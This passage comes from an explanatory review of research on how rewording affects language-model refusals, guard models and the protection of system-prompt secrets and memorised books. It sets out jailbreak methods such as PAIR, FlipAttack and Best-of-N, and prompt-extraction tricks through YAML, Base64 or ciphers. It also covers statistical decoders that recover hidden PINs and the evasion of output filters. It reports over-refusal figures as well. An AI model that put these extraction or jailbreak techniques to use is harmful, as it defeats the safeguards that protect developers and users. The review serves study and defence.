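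The effect also appeared with real documents. Kucherenko and colleagues split 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information. Adding the supreme-court introduction raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Apertus's rate rose most in French, from 1.1% to 19.3%. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing, with or without the introduction. A court that tested its model in only one language could miss refusals in another.

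It is not yet known why stating a profession has this effect. Jailbreaks often include false claims of authority, so safety training may have made these models more likely to refuse requests that contain such claims. Kucherenko and colleagues cite a similar finding from cybersecurity, where telling a model that the user had permission made it refuse more often. A model cannot check either claim from the text alone.

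Earlier messages in a conversation can change how a model responds to an identically worded request. In the main part of the persuasion study, Jordan asked nine current models for mildly critical opinions, such as which institution of a given kind most deserved some criticism. In some conversations, the user first made a much more extreme version of the request, which the model usually refused. Claude Opus 5 then answered the milder question 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when the conversation opened with that question. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Asking an innocent factual question first lowered the answer rate for all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points.

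## Why refusals depend on wording and what reduces the dependence

Rewording a harmful request can change whether a model refuses it, even when the request still asks for the same thing. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Safety training may teach a model to react to features that merely accompany harmful requests, and the parts of the model that detect harm may respond to particular words. Testing these explanations usually requires retraining a model or examining its internals, so nearly all the experiments use small open models from 2023 and 2024. The results are better evidence about mechanisms than about how often current commercial products fail.

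### Harmless cues in harmful requests

Refusal training shows a model many harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, note that these requests also contain harmless content. One of their examples asks for help with a testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is wrong, but the model also learns to associate refusal with making a video and with the words "can you help me". They call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

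To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A request about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless request at three levels. Level 1 changes the words but keeps every object and action. Level 2 may drop one object or action. Level 3 may drop any number, so the example becomes a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

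The table shows how often two models refused these requests before and after safety training that weighted refusals at 20% and ordinary helpful answers at 80%. The Llama 3 model had already been modified to remove its refusals before this training.

| Harmless request | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
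| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Paraphrasing at level 1 hardly changed the refusal rate, which fell substantially only when the rewriting dropped content. Refusals therefore seem to depend mostly on the objects and actions in a request, not its exact words. Even at level 3, Llama 3 refused far more than before training, so part of the over-refusal was general caution. The experiment included no reworded harmful requests, so it is better evidence about over-refusal than about jailbreaks.

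### Stock refusals and risky words

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trace part of this dependence on wording to the refusals in the training data. A typical refusal opens with a stock apology and then gives a reason. The apology barely changes with the request, so a model can learn to produce it whenever a risky phrase appears, such as "blow up" in a question about a balloon.

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests answered with reasons alone. They also trained it on five other versions of the data, each of which added the stock refusal only to requests containing one particular word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). They tested each model on 50 harmless questions per word. Adding the refusal to "shoot" requests lowered the share of harmless "shoot" questions the model answered from 88% to 72%. The share fell from 80% to 70% for "drug", from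 64% to 52% for "steal", and from 82% to 76% for "kill", a difference of three questions. "Money" had the largest fall, from 60% to 36%, but its share also fell to 42% in the four versions that targeted other words, so most of the fall did not come from adding the refusal to "money" requests.

A fixed opening may make a model answer fewer harmless questions even if the opening isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before each reason, the model answered 44% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 71% for reasons alone and 39% for reasons after a stock refusal.

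### Features that register harm

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. These lists are hard to interpret because each number plays a part in many different concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates such a list z as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

z ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b.

Each v is a dictionary entry, called a feature, and its coefficient a measures how active that feature is. Most coefficients are zero for any given text, and b is a constant. A feature often responds to something recognisable, such as mentions of bombs, and researchers can turn the feature up or down to see how the model's answer changes.

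In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven kinds of harm, they looked for features that, when suppressed, made the model comply. They classed the features common to all seven as refusal features and the others as harm features. The most influential harm features often corresponded to the specific word that activated them.

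Suppressing the harm features cut the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models. Suppressing a hundred times as many randomly chosen features cut it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Harm features therefore help trigger refusal, and a request that avoids the words they respond to may not trigger it.

Yeo and colleagues then examined harmful requests that had been paraphrased to look innocent. They used GPT-4o to turn each one back into a plainly harmful request and kept only those that the model being tested, Gemma or Llama, refused in the plain version. They then compared that model's internal state on the two versions. When the innocent wording worked as a jailbreak, it reduced the activity of the refusal features by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. When it failed, the reductions were only 18% and 10%.

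In Llama, the successful rewordings reduced the harm features by only 10%, so the model may have represented the requests as harmful but still complied. A simple classifier applied to Llama's whole internal state gives this some support, because it labelled 97% of the successful rewordings harmful. But the test included no harmless requests in similarly elaborate wording, so the classifier may have learned to label any elaborate request harmful.

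### One direction or several

A simpler account of refusal uses a single direction in the model's internal state. Researchers compute it by averaging the state over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. To remove the direction r from a state h, they subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h − (h · r / ‖r‖²) r.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed this direction from four models that had complied with at most 2.5% of plain harmful requests. The models then complied with 60% to 92%. All six jailbreaks they examined also weakened this direction, by up to 83%. A wording that suppresses this one direction can therefore be enough to avoid a refusal.

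But in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found a different direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusing to help with crimes, declining questions that treat the model as human, and declining incomplete requests. The cosine similarity between two of these directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Removing the direction for a single kind of refusal reversed between 0% and 73.5% of the refusals in a mixed test, depending on the direction and the model. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds reversed between 69.5% and 87.1%.

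Refusal has several components, but they overlap. Adding almost any of the eleven directions at full strength made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected how they phrased the refusal. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features shared across the kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a style or subject. A developer therefore can't make a model less sensitive to wording just by strengthening refusal, because over-refusal rises with it.

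### Guard models

Separate guard models, which a developer might add to catch what the main model misses, are also language models, and their judgements also depend on wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models that score a chatbot's answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). They wrote a set of refusals that all meant the same thing. On Llama Guard 3 8B, changing a formal refusal to "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" moved the score by as much as 0.988.

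That was the worst case. The guard reads the user's prompt along with the answer, and the large drops occurred only with some prompts. Every version of the refusal averaged at least 0.959 across all prompts.

The guards had a more serious problem with machine paraphrases of other answers. Pinneri and Louizos counted an answer as flipped if at least one paraphrase moved its score across 0.5, the threshold between safe and unsafe. Fewer than 1% of the answers that the guards had confidently called safe flipped, but between 36% and 75% of those confidently called unsafe did. An attacker who could get a model to reword its harmful answer would therefore have a fair chance of getting it past the guard. Some of the flips may have been correct, because the small model that checked the paraphrases sometimes accepted ones that changed the meaning.

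Their remedy needs no human labels. The guard scores an answer and its paraphrases, giving p₁ to pₙ, and training pulls these scores towards a common target p̂ by minimising

(1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

Using the mean of the paraphrases' scores as the target made the guards more consistent, but partly by making them call more answers safe, which lowered their accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos instead chose a target that depends on how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, so that those few don't raise the scores of the whole group. If a few score much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile, and otherwise it is about the 40th.

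After this training, the average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7% on Llama Guard 3 8B, and it also fell on the other five guards. (The average gives equal weight to the groups of answers the guard had called safe, unsafe and uncertain, regardless of their size.) Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by one to three percentage points on five guards and barely changed on the sixth.

The results on unseen wordings were mixed. Pinneri and Louizos tested the guards on answers rewritten in styles absent from the training, including legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe answers became less common on all six guards, falling from 58.3% to 37.0% on Llama Guard 3 8B. Flips among confidently safe answers became more common on three of the six, rising from 18.9% to 26.9% on the larger Granite Guardian. These flips are false alarms that could block harmless answers. Both Granite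 models' confidence scores also became less reliable guides to their accuracy. The study tested ordinary rewording, not attacks, so it doesn't show how well the retrained guards would resist someone searching for a wording that passes.

### Changing the training data

Xue and colleagues' remedy for refusal triggers is to put them back into the training data with helpful answers, so that the model learns that the cues alone are no reason to refuse. They used 248 such examples in place of about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general training set. These are the results on the Llama 3 model:

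| Training | Ordinary questions refused (Koala) | Harmless database questions refused (SQL-1K) | Harmless but risky-looking requests refused (OR-Bench) | Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and Alpaca | 57.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and triggers | 21.1% | 5.4% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The triggers prevented much of the over-refusal that the usual mixture caused, but the model gave a few more harmful answers. Over-refusal was still well above its level before safety training. The improvement depended on how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones. With level 2 rewrites as the training examples, the model refused 54.6% of ordinary questions, nearly as many as with Alpaca.

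All these test prompts were new to the model, but the study did not test the same harmful request in different wordings. It also identified refusals by stock phrases, so a reply that declined in other words would count as a failure to refuse.

Kim and Kim remedy this by leaving out the stock refusal and training on the reasons alone. This raised the share of XSTest questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 39% to 71%, and to 80% when each reason named the particular thing requested. On Mistral 7B, the share rose from 49% to 75%, and to 83% with the more specific reasons. Compliance with plainly harmful requests rose slightly on most tests but stayed at or below 8%.

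Kim and Kim also used four fixed benchmarks containing jailbreak-style prompts, many in wordings absent from the training data. Llama complied with an average of 20% of these prompts after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on the full answers. For Mistral, the figures were 15% and 16%. The change in training made the models more useful without noticeably affecting their resistance to disguised requests. Kim and Kim did not run a tuned attack.

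Both remedies mainly correct over-refusal. Unlike past-tense fine-tuning, neither adds reworded harmful requests to the training data, so there is little reason to expect them to make a model refuse a harmful request worded in a new way.

### Spreading refusal over several features

Coalson and Hong's method aims to make a model keep refusing harmful requests when a jailbreak suppresses some of its refusal directions. It finds the direction that currently controls refusal, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next direction, removes both, and trains again, for ten rounds. Each round also trains the model to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

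The method worked as intended on Llama 3 8B. Removing all ten directions from the finished model raised its compliance with harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a variant that had removed only the latest direction in each round, compliance rose to 97%. The jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by between 10% and 58%, but no attack suppressed all of them. The last five were almost inactive, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds produced another mechanism that their method cannot detect.

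The evaluation used six attacks. Three of these, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, optimised their prompts against each defended model. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak templates, and PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request in response to the target's replies. The other three were a set of jailbreaks collected from the internet; FlipAttack, which reverses the word order and asks the model to restore it; and PAP, which rewords a request as a persuasive appeal. Each cell in the table gives the figure before and after training.

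| Model | Average ASR, six attacks | PAIR | PAP | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 11.0% → 4.0% | 2.2% → 0.2% | 28% → 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 18.5% → 1.5% | 3.2% → 0.1% | 2% → 8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 31.0% → 2.0% | 5.2% → 0.1% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 32.0% → 3.0% | 2.9% → 0.1% | 0% → 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 27.0% → 1.0% | 7.5% → 0.3% | 6% → 4% |

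The PAIR results are the most relevant to rewording, because PAIR writes fluent prompts and revises them using the defended model's responses. The training did not use PAIR's prompts, so they tested unseen wordings. PAP was weak even against the original models, so the defence had little room to improve on them.

The training also helped against random misspelling. Best-of-N jailbreaking sends many versions of a request, with letters shuffled and capitals changed. With up to 7,200 versions per request, it succeeded against Llama 2 on 98% of requests before the training and 14% after. On Granite 4.1 8B, a model from 2026, the training reduced the average ASR over the six main attacks from 46.0% to 1.9%.

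Over-refusal rose on four of the five models in the table, and nearly doubled on Llama 2. On the fifth, Granite, it fell from 6% to zero. The test may understate over-refusal, because it used only 50 XSTest prompts and the training included 200 others from the same collection.

Some attacks still worked after training. FlipAttack succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3 8B complied with more than 83% of requests when the attacker could write the first words of the reply.

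The low figures also may not hold against a more determined attacker. The attacks ran with their default settings, and none was redesigned to suppress several directions at once, which is the obvious way to tune an attack to this defence. Circuit Breakers, which also works on a model's internal activations, had looked strong until Nasr and colleagues tuned an attack to it. In Coalson and Hong's tests, an older defence, LAT, had an average ASR of 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for the new method, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet human testers in Li, Han and colleagues' 2024 study had beaten LAT on most requests.

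### Paraphrasing the input

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and have another model paraphrase each request before it reaches the main one. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes combining paraphrasing with a perplexity filter to disrupt adversarial prompts.

Paraphrasing a prompt disrupts suffixes from attacks such as GCG because each suffix works only as the exact sequence of tokens that the attack's search found. Changing a few of those tokens can make the suffix useless, and a paraphrasing model usually drops or scrambles the whole string because it is meaningless.

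A good paraphrase preserves the meaning of a fluent rewording, including its framing. If a pupil asks the maths tutor how last year's class solved 3x + 5 = 20, the paraphrase might ask what method last year's pupils used for that equation. The question is still about the past, and the tutor may still give the solution. To remove the framing, the paraphrasing model would have to work out what the pupil really wants, which is the judgement the tutor got wrong.

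An attack can also be tuned so that a meaningless string survives paraphrasing. Zhan and colleagues tuned theirs to make the paraphrasing model copy the string intact, and it succeeded more than half the time on both agents they tested. The attacks were planted instructions, so the results don't show how often a reworded harmful request would get through.

Zhou and colleagues found that models sometimes answer a harmless prompt in its original wording but refuse it in another. Paraphrasing prompts before the model sees them could therefore also cause over-refusal, and users would not see the wording that the model refused.

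## How rewording changes whether a model reveals protected content

Rewording can also get a model to reveal protected text. Researchers can check for this more exactly than for harmful compliance, because they can plant a secret and search the reply for it, whereas a judge has to decide whether an answer gives real help with a crime. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave each model a random code of 16 letters and digits, and counted an attack as successful only if a reply contained the exact code. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ such codes, so a model has practically no chance of guessing the right one.

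One study tested 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The system prompt forbade each model to reveal a secret code in any form, including translations, riddles and games. An AI agent steered by a researcher persuaded 296 models (82%) to reveal their codes. Attempts on another 50 were still pending at the end, so some of those models might also have revealed their codes. Counting four models added later, the agent obtained 300 codes, 170 of them with the help of a language other than English, most often French. This is weak evidence that French is especially effective, because the count records only the first technique that worked on each model, so trying French early would inflate its count.

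The security foundation OWASP advises developers that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret", and *Just Ask* (2026) concludes that no current technology can keep a system prompt secret. Developers still put passwords and access keys in system prompts and instruct the model not to reveal them.

### Asking for the system prompt in another format

How well an instruction to keep content secret works depends on how the user asks. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system instructions for assistants in finance, healthcare and other fields, each containing something sensitive, such as a key. They kept the 46 that the models did not disclose when asked directly. Then they asked for the same instructions in a different format, such as YAML or TOML (two common configuration file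 formats), Morse code, or Base64, which turns text into a string that looks random. The wording of these requests differed only in the name of the format.

A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked whether each reply disclosed any part of the instruction. The table shows the share of instructions that leaked before and after Sahu and colleagues rewrote the confidentiality rule.

| Model | YAML | TOML | Base64 |
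|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% → 63% | 91% → 41% | 9% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% → 35% | 87% → 28% | 4% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% → 4% | 63% → 7% | 4% → 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% → 54% | 87% → 61% | 9% → 4% |
| Mistral Small | 66% → 24% | 76% → 10% | 21% → 0% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 77% → 50% | 80% → 57% | 17% → 0% |
| Granite 4.0 | 50% → 29% | 53% → 9% | 26% → 0% |

Sahu and colleagues say leak rates for structured formats often exceed 90%, but only GPT-4.1 mini exceeded 90% on any single format. They also report higher figures for whole categories of format. For four of the models, these figures seem to count an instruction as leaked if any format in the category worked. For the other three, they are averages, so the models can't be compared fairly. The percentages for those three models also fit sets of about 30 instructions, not 46.

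They suggest that a model treats a request for a YAML file as a routine formatting job and doesn't recognise it as a request for the secret. This fits the lower leak rates for Base64 and Morse code, which disguise the letters but look less like ordinary office work. Some of the difference could come from the judge, which may have missed leaks in text it had to decode first.

Very small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking for a "TOML comment" worked more often than asking for TOML, and "your system instruction" often produced a different result from "the system instruction you have been given". Sahu and colleagues observed these differences but give no figures for them.

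GPT-OSS-120B was used to expand the confidentiality rule to make it more effective. The original rule might be that a key is strictly confidential and the model must not reveal, repeat or mention it. The expanded version was a numbered list of constraints that forbade revealing any part of the key or anything from which a user could reconstruct it, required the model to refuse any request that would lead to either, and gave the rule priority over all other instructions. Leaks became less common on every model, even though the new rule did not name YAML or any other format. The improvement was large on Gemini 2.5 Flash and small on Llama 3 8B, which got slightly worse on a few formats.

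The rewritten rule was tested only against the same fixed requests, none of which was designed to get around it. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that even a plain instruction not to disclose the system prompt greatly weakened extraction attacks, but these attacks were also not adapted to the instruction.

### Confidentiality rules against an attacker that learns

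An attacker that takes the defence into account is much more successful. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a system prompt and tested nine configurations, one with no defence. Their attacking program sent ten messages per round, kept the five that revealed most, and had a language model rewrite them for the next round. When the target blocked requests that used one name for the hidden text but partly answered a request that used a synonym, the program kept the synonym and used it in later messages.

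A scoring rule added 0.30 for each secret in a reply, 0.10 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt. A score of 0.9 therefore normally means that all three secrets appeared in one reply. Both attacker and target used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off.

| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's message for known attack patterns | 39 |
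| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| A stated ranking of system prompt above user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the main prompt | 277 |
| All of these together | not in 500 rounds |
| A filter on the model's output | not in 500 rounds |
| All of these together, with the output filter | not in 500 rounds |

The attacker usually made almost no progress for a long time and then got everything in a single round, so a short test would have missed most of these failures. With security rules before and after the prompt, 0.4% of attacks leaked anything in the first 25 rounds, and none revealed a secret. The ranking of the defences is less certain, because each of the five that failed seems to have had only one long run.

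Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but this is true only of each one used alone. The combination without the output filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst score was 0.10, too low to include a secret. By their own scoring, then, several weak defences together protected all three secrets for 500 rounds. From this result, they claim only that layering limits the damage.

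They also attacked three models that had their usual safety settings on but no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed all three secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also disclosed all three, but took 300 rounds. Each model served as its own attacker, so Claude may have taken longer because it defends better or because it attacks worse.

### What an output filter misses

The output filter was ordinary software that blocked any reply containing strings from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report that it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, three with the filter alone and three with every defence. That would total 30,000, so the 15,000 probably refers to each configuration. Many of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of security testing.

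This sort of filter has an advantage, because rewording a request can't change the rule it applies. But the perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring rule both checked whether the reply contained the secret as a string. Almost any reply that passed the filter would therefore be scored as not leaking the secret. Rando and colleagues had warned about this design.

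Suppose the secret is "maple". The filter stops a reply containing "maple" but passes "m, a, p, l, e" and "zncyr", which is "maple" with each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that spelling out, encoding or paraphrasing a secret would get past both their filter and their scoring. The attacking program could not learn to do this because it learned only from the score, and a reply that revealed the secret in code scored nothing.

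Other experiments suggest that models will produce such replies. GPT-4.1 mini leaked 30% of Sahu and colleagues' original instructions when asked for them in the 13-place cipher, and attackers in the SaTML competition got past filters by having the model describe a secret's characters. But a YAML or TOML file usually leaves a key intact, so a string filter should catch many of the leaks in the formats that worked best for attackers. Such a filter is worth adding, but 15,000 attacks without a detected leak don't prove that no secret got out.

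The filter's designer can decode common ciphers before checking, but cannot list every possible code. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave a personal assistant a file containing an invented nine-digit Social Security number. They then trained a second model to write requests that led the assistant to use an unusual code, expressing each digit as a number of exclamation marks. The two assistants they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did not reveal the number when asked directly. With the trained requests, they recovered all nine digits from Gemini in 29 of 70 trials, and its replies never contained the number in plain form. They succeeded with Claude in 52 of 70 trials, but in 69 of the 70 Claude wrote the number out before encoding it, so a string filter covering the whole output could have caught it.

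Keeping the secret away from the model is safer. Deep and colleagues recommend storing credentials in separate software that performs the sensitive action when the model requests it. Users could still trick the model into requesting the wrong action, but the model would have no credentials to disclose.

### Secrets in answers to harmless questions

An assistant needs private details in its context to manage someone's calendar or medical appointments. Fairoze and colleagues found that these details can affect a model's answers even when the model refuses to reveal them and the user asks only harmless questions.

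They gave eight commercial models a secret number and an instruction to keep it private. All eight refused every one of 160 direct requests. The attack instead collected answers to requests such as one for a list of random numbers. It has two stages:

1. The attacker opens an account with the same model, writes system prompts containing made-up secrets, and collects the model's answers to harmless requests. With these, the attacker trains a small language model, the decoder, to predict each secret's digits from the answers.
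2. The attacker sends similar requests to the victim's assistant and runs the decoder on its replies.

For two-digit secrets, the best decoders recovered every test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, which random guessing would recover 0.01% of the time, the highest recovery rate was 82%, on Claude. The attacker achieved this by working out one digit at a time, asking for numbers that began with the digits already guessed. Fixed requests recovered 44% on Claude. On Gemini, the digit-by-digit method lowered recovery from 44% to 23%. Recovery from GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast was never better than chance for secrets of four or more digits.

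Fairoze and colleagues propose that much of the leak comes from suppression, meaning that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it. If a maths tutor's secret code is 47 and a pupil asks for random two-digit numbers, 47 should come up about once in every hundred. If it never comes up, a pupil who collects enough lists can notice the gap. For a secret of N digits, they define

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ,

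where P(secret) is the share of N-digit numbers in the model's answers that match the secret. Suppression is 0 if the secret appears as often as chance predicts and 1 if it never appears.

To support this idea, the researchers put other numbers of the same length in the context without marking them as secret. From the models that leaked, the decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance, but none of the unmarked numbers. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

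Avoiding the number can't be the whole explanation, because the secret somehow affected the rest of the answer too. In another test, with one-digit secrets and ordinary questions from real users, Fairoze and colleagues deleted every digit from the answers before analysing them. A decoder using a numerical summary of the remaining text still identified Claude's secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

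The attack works only if the attacker knows which model the victim uses and how many digits the secret has, and if the system prompt singles out that value for protection. The victim's assistant must also answer repeated requests for the kind of text that leaks the secret. In the main tests, lists of numbers leaked most, while stories, recipes and ordinary conversation leaked almost nothing. Training the four-digit decoder took 200,000 queries, which would cost about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 at August 2026 prices, but the attacker could then use the decoder on any customer's assistant built on that model.

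Placing the secret in realistic surroundings can make the attack much harder. When Fairoze and colleagues moved a two-digit secret from a prominent line to a memory file full of other numbers, the rate of exact recovery from Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 38% to 3%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it stayed between 54% and 62% in every arrangement. All the numbers were random, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on a real PIN, which might be a birthday.

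An attacker who has the model's weights needs no decoder. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and collected lists of random numbers. They then inserted candidate PINs into a copy of the prompt and calculated how probable each one made the observed lists. For a list of tokens y₁ to y_T, the score of a candidate s is

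(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | prompt containing s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Adding up the scores over about 20 lists and choosing the PIN with the highest total identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly. The researchers had first discarded every list containing the PIN, its digits in another order, or a number differing from it by one digit, so a filter for near-copies would not have prevented the leak. The full search did much worse on two other open models, recovering one of six PINs on one and none of six on the other.

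### Whether a stricter confidentiality rule helps

If suppression causes the leak, telling a model more firmly to protect a number could make the number easier to recover. Fairoze and colleagues tested this with two-digit secrets and differently worded instructions. The table gives the share of individual digits that the decoder got right. Random guessing would score 0.1.

| Confidentiality instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
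|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal policy | 0.643 | 0.618 | 0.683 |
| Standard instruction | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.703 |
| One short sentence | 0.054 | 0.170 | 0.695 |
| Note in a personal memory file | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.656 |

On Claude and GPT-5.4, guesses of the secret were most accurate under the long policy, even though that policy forbade encoding or transforming the secret. Gemini leaked heavily under every wording.

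The low figures may be partly due to the decoder. Fairoze and colleagues trained it only on answers given under the standard instruction, and a decoder trained on answers given under the short one might do better. The test also used only ten secrets. But the suppression measure, which doesn't depend on a decoder, shows the same pattern for Claude. It was highest under the most forceful wording and close to zero under the casual ones.

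Bhardwaj and colleagues found the opposite on Qwen3-8B. They tried to identify, from a single list, which of four PINs the prompt contained, or whether it contained none. With an ordinary secrecy instruction, they were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This fell to 60.0% when the instruction also told the model not to let the password affect its numbers, 50.4% when it told the model to act as if there were no password, and 44.0% when it warned of an audit for leaks. The results may differ because these instructions addressed the indirect leak, while the long policy in the other study mainly forbade disclosure. The models and attacks also differed, and neither group tested the other's wording.

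A model can also reveal a secret word through a story that never uses it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word and asked each to write a story without revealing it. The word never appeared in the stories. A second copy of the model was then given a secret word and two stories, and chose which story had been written with that word in the prompt. For stories by Claude Opus 4.6, it was right 78.1% of the time. One story written with "lighthouse" as the secret was about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

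When the instruction also told Claude to avoid any theme or image connected with the word, the reader was right only 25.0% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Always choosing the story the reader rejected would therefore have been right 75% of the time. The model avoided the secret so thoroughly that the avoidance became a clue. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same instruction, set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but set the one whose secret word was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room.

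But the stricter instruction did make the secret word harder to name. When readers had up to 20 guesses at the exact word, instead of a choice between two stories, they named it in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 under the stricter one. Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the word was.

The value of a confidentiality rule depends on whom the developer wants to stop. Adding an explicit rule is an easy way to improve protection against users who ask for the system prompt in an unusual format. But the same rule may help an attacker who can collect many answers and analyse them statistically, though such attackers are probably much rarer.

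### Books that a model has memorised

It is harder for a company to remove a book from a trained model than a password from a prompt. Many models can reproduce parts of books in their training data, which companies try to prevent by training the models to refuse and by adding filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

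They gave each model the opening words of a book and an instruction to continue the text exactly. If the model came close to the real next words, they kept asking it to continue until it refused, announced the end of the book or reached a limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so Ahmed and colleagues used Best-of-N jailbreaking, altering the instruction at random until one version worked. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

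| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

As in the past-tense study, each rewording was also another attempt, so the counts of 258 and 5,179 don't show how much was due to repeated attempts alone.

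Models that had started reproducing the text did not always continue. Claude sometimes refused long continuations until Ahmed and colleagues limited each reply to 250 tokens. A safeguard against reciting copyrighted material at first stopped Gemini from returning text after several replies, and they avoided it by changing Gemini's settings and adding a few words to the request. GPT-4.1 refused to go on after the first chapter. They recovered more by starting afresh at each chapter and repeating refused requests, so the 4.0% partly reflects where the procedure stopped.

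The results for this book are not typical. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books, most of which an earlier study had found were well memorised by an open model, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. Claude reproduced four books almost completely, two of them still in copyright in the United States, though the researchers note that there are easier ways to pirate a book. They chose different settings for each model and mostly reported the best run, and they warn against using the figures to rank the models.

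As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. None of the four models continued its opening correctly, so the long matches are unlikely to be lucky guesses. However, the check used only one book and ended before the stage that measures recovery.

### How much matching text counts as a leak

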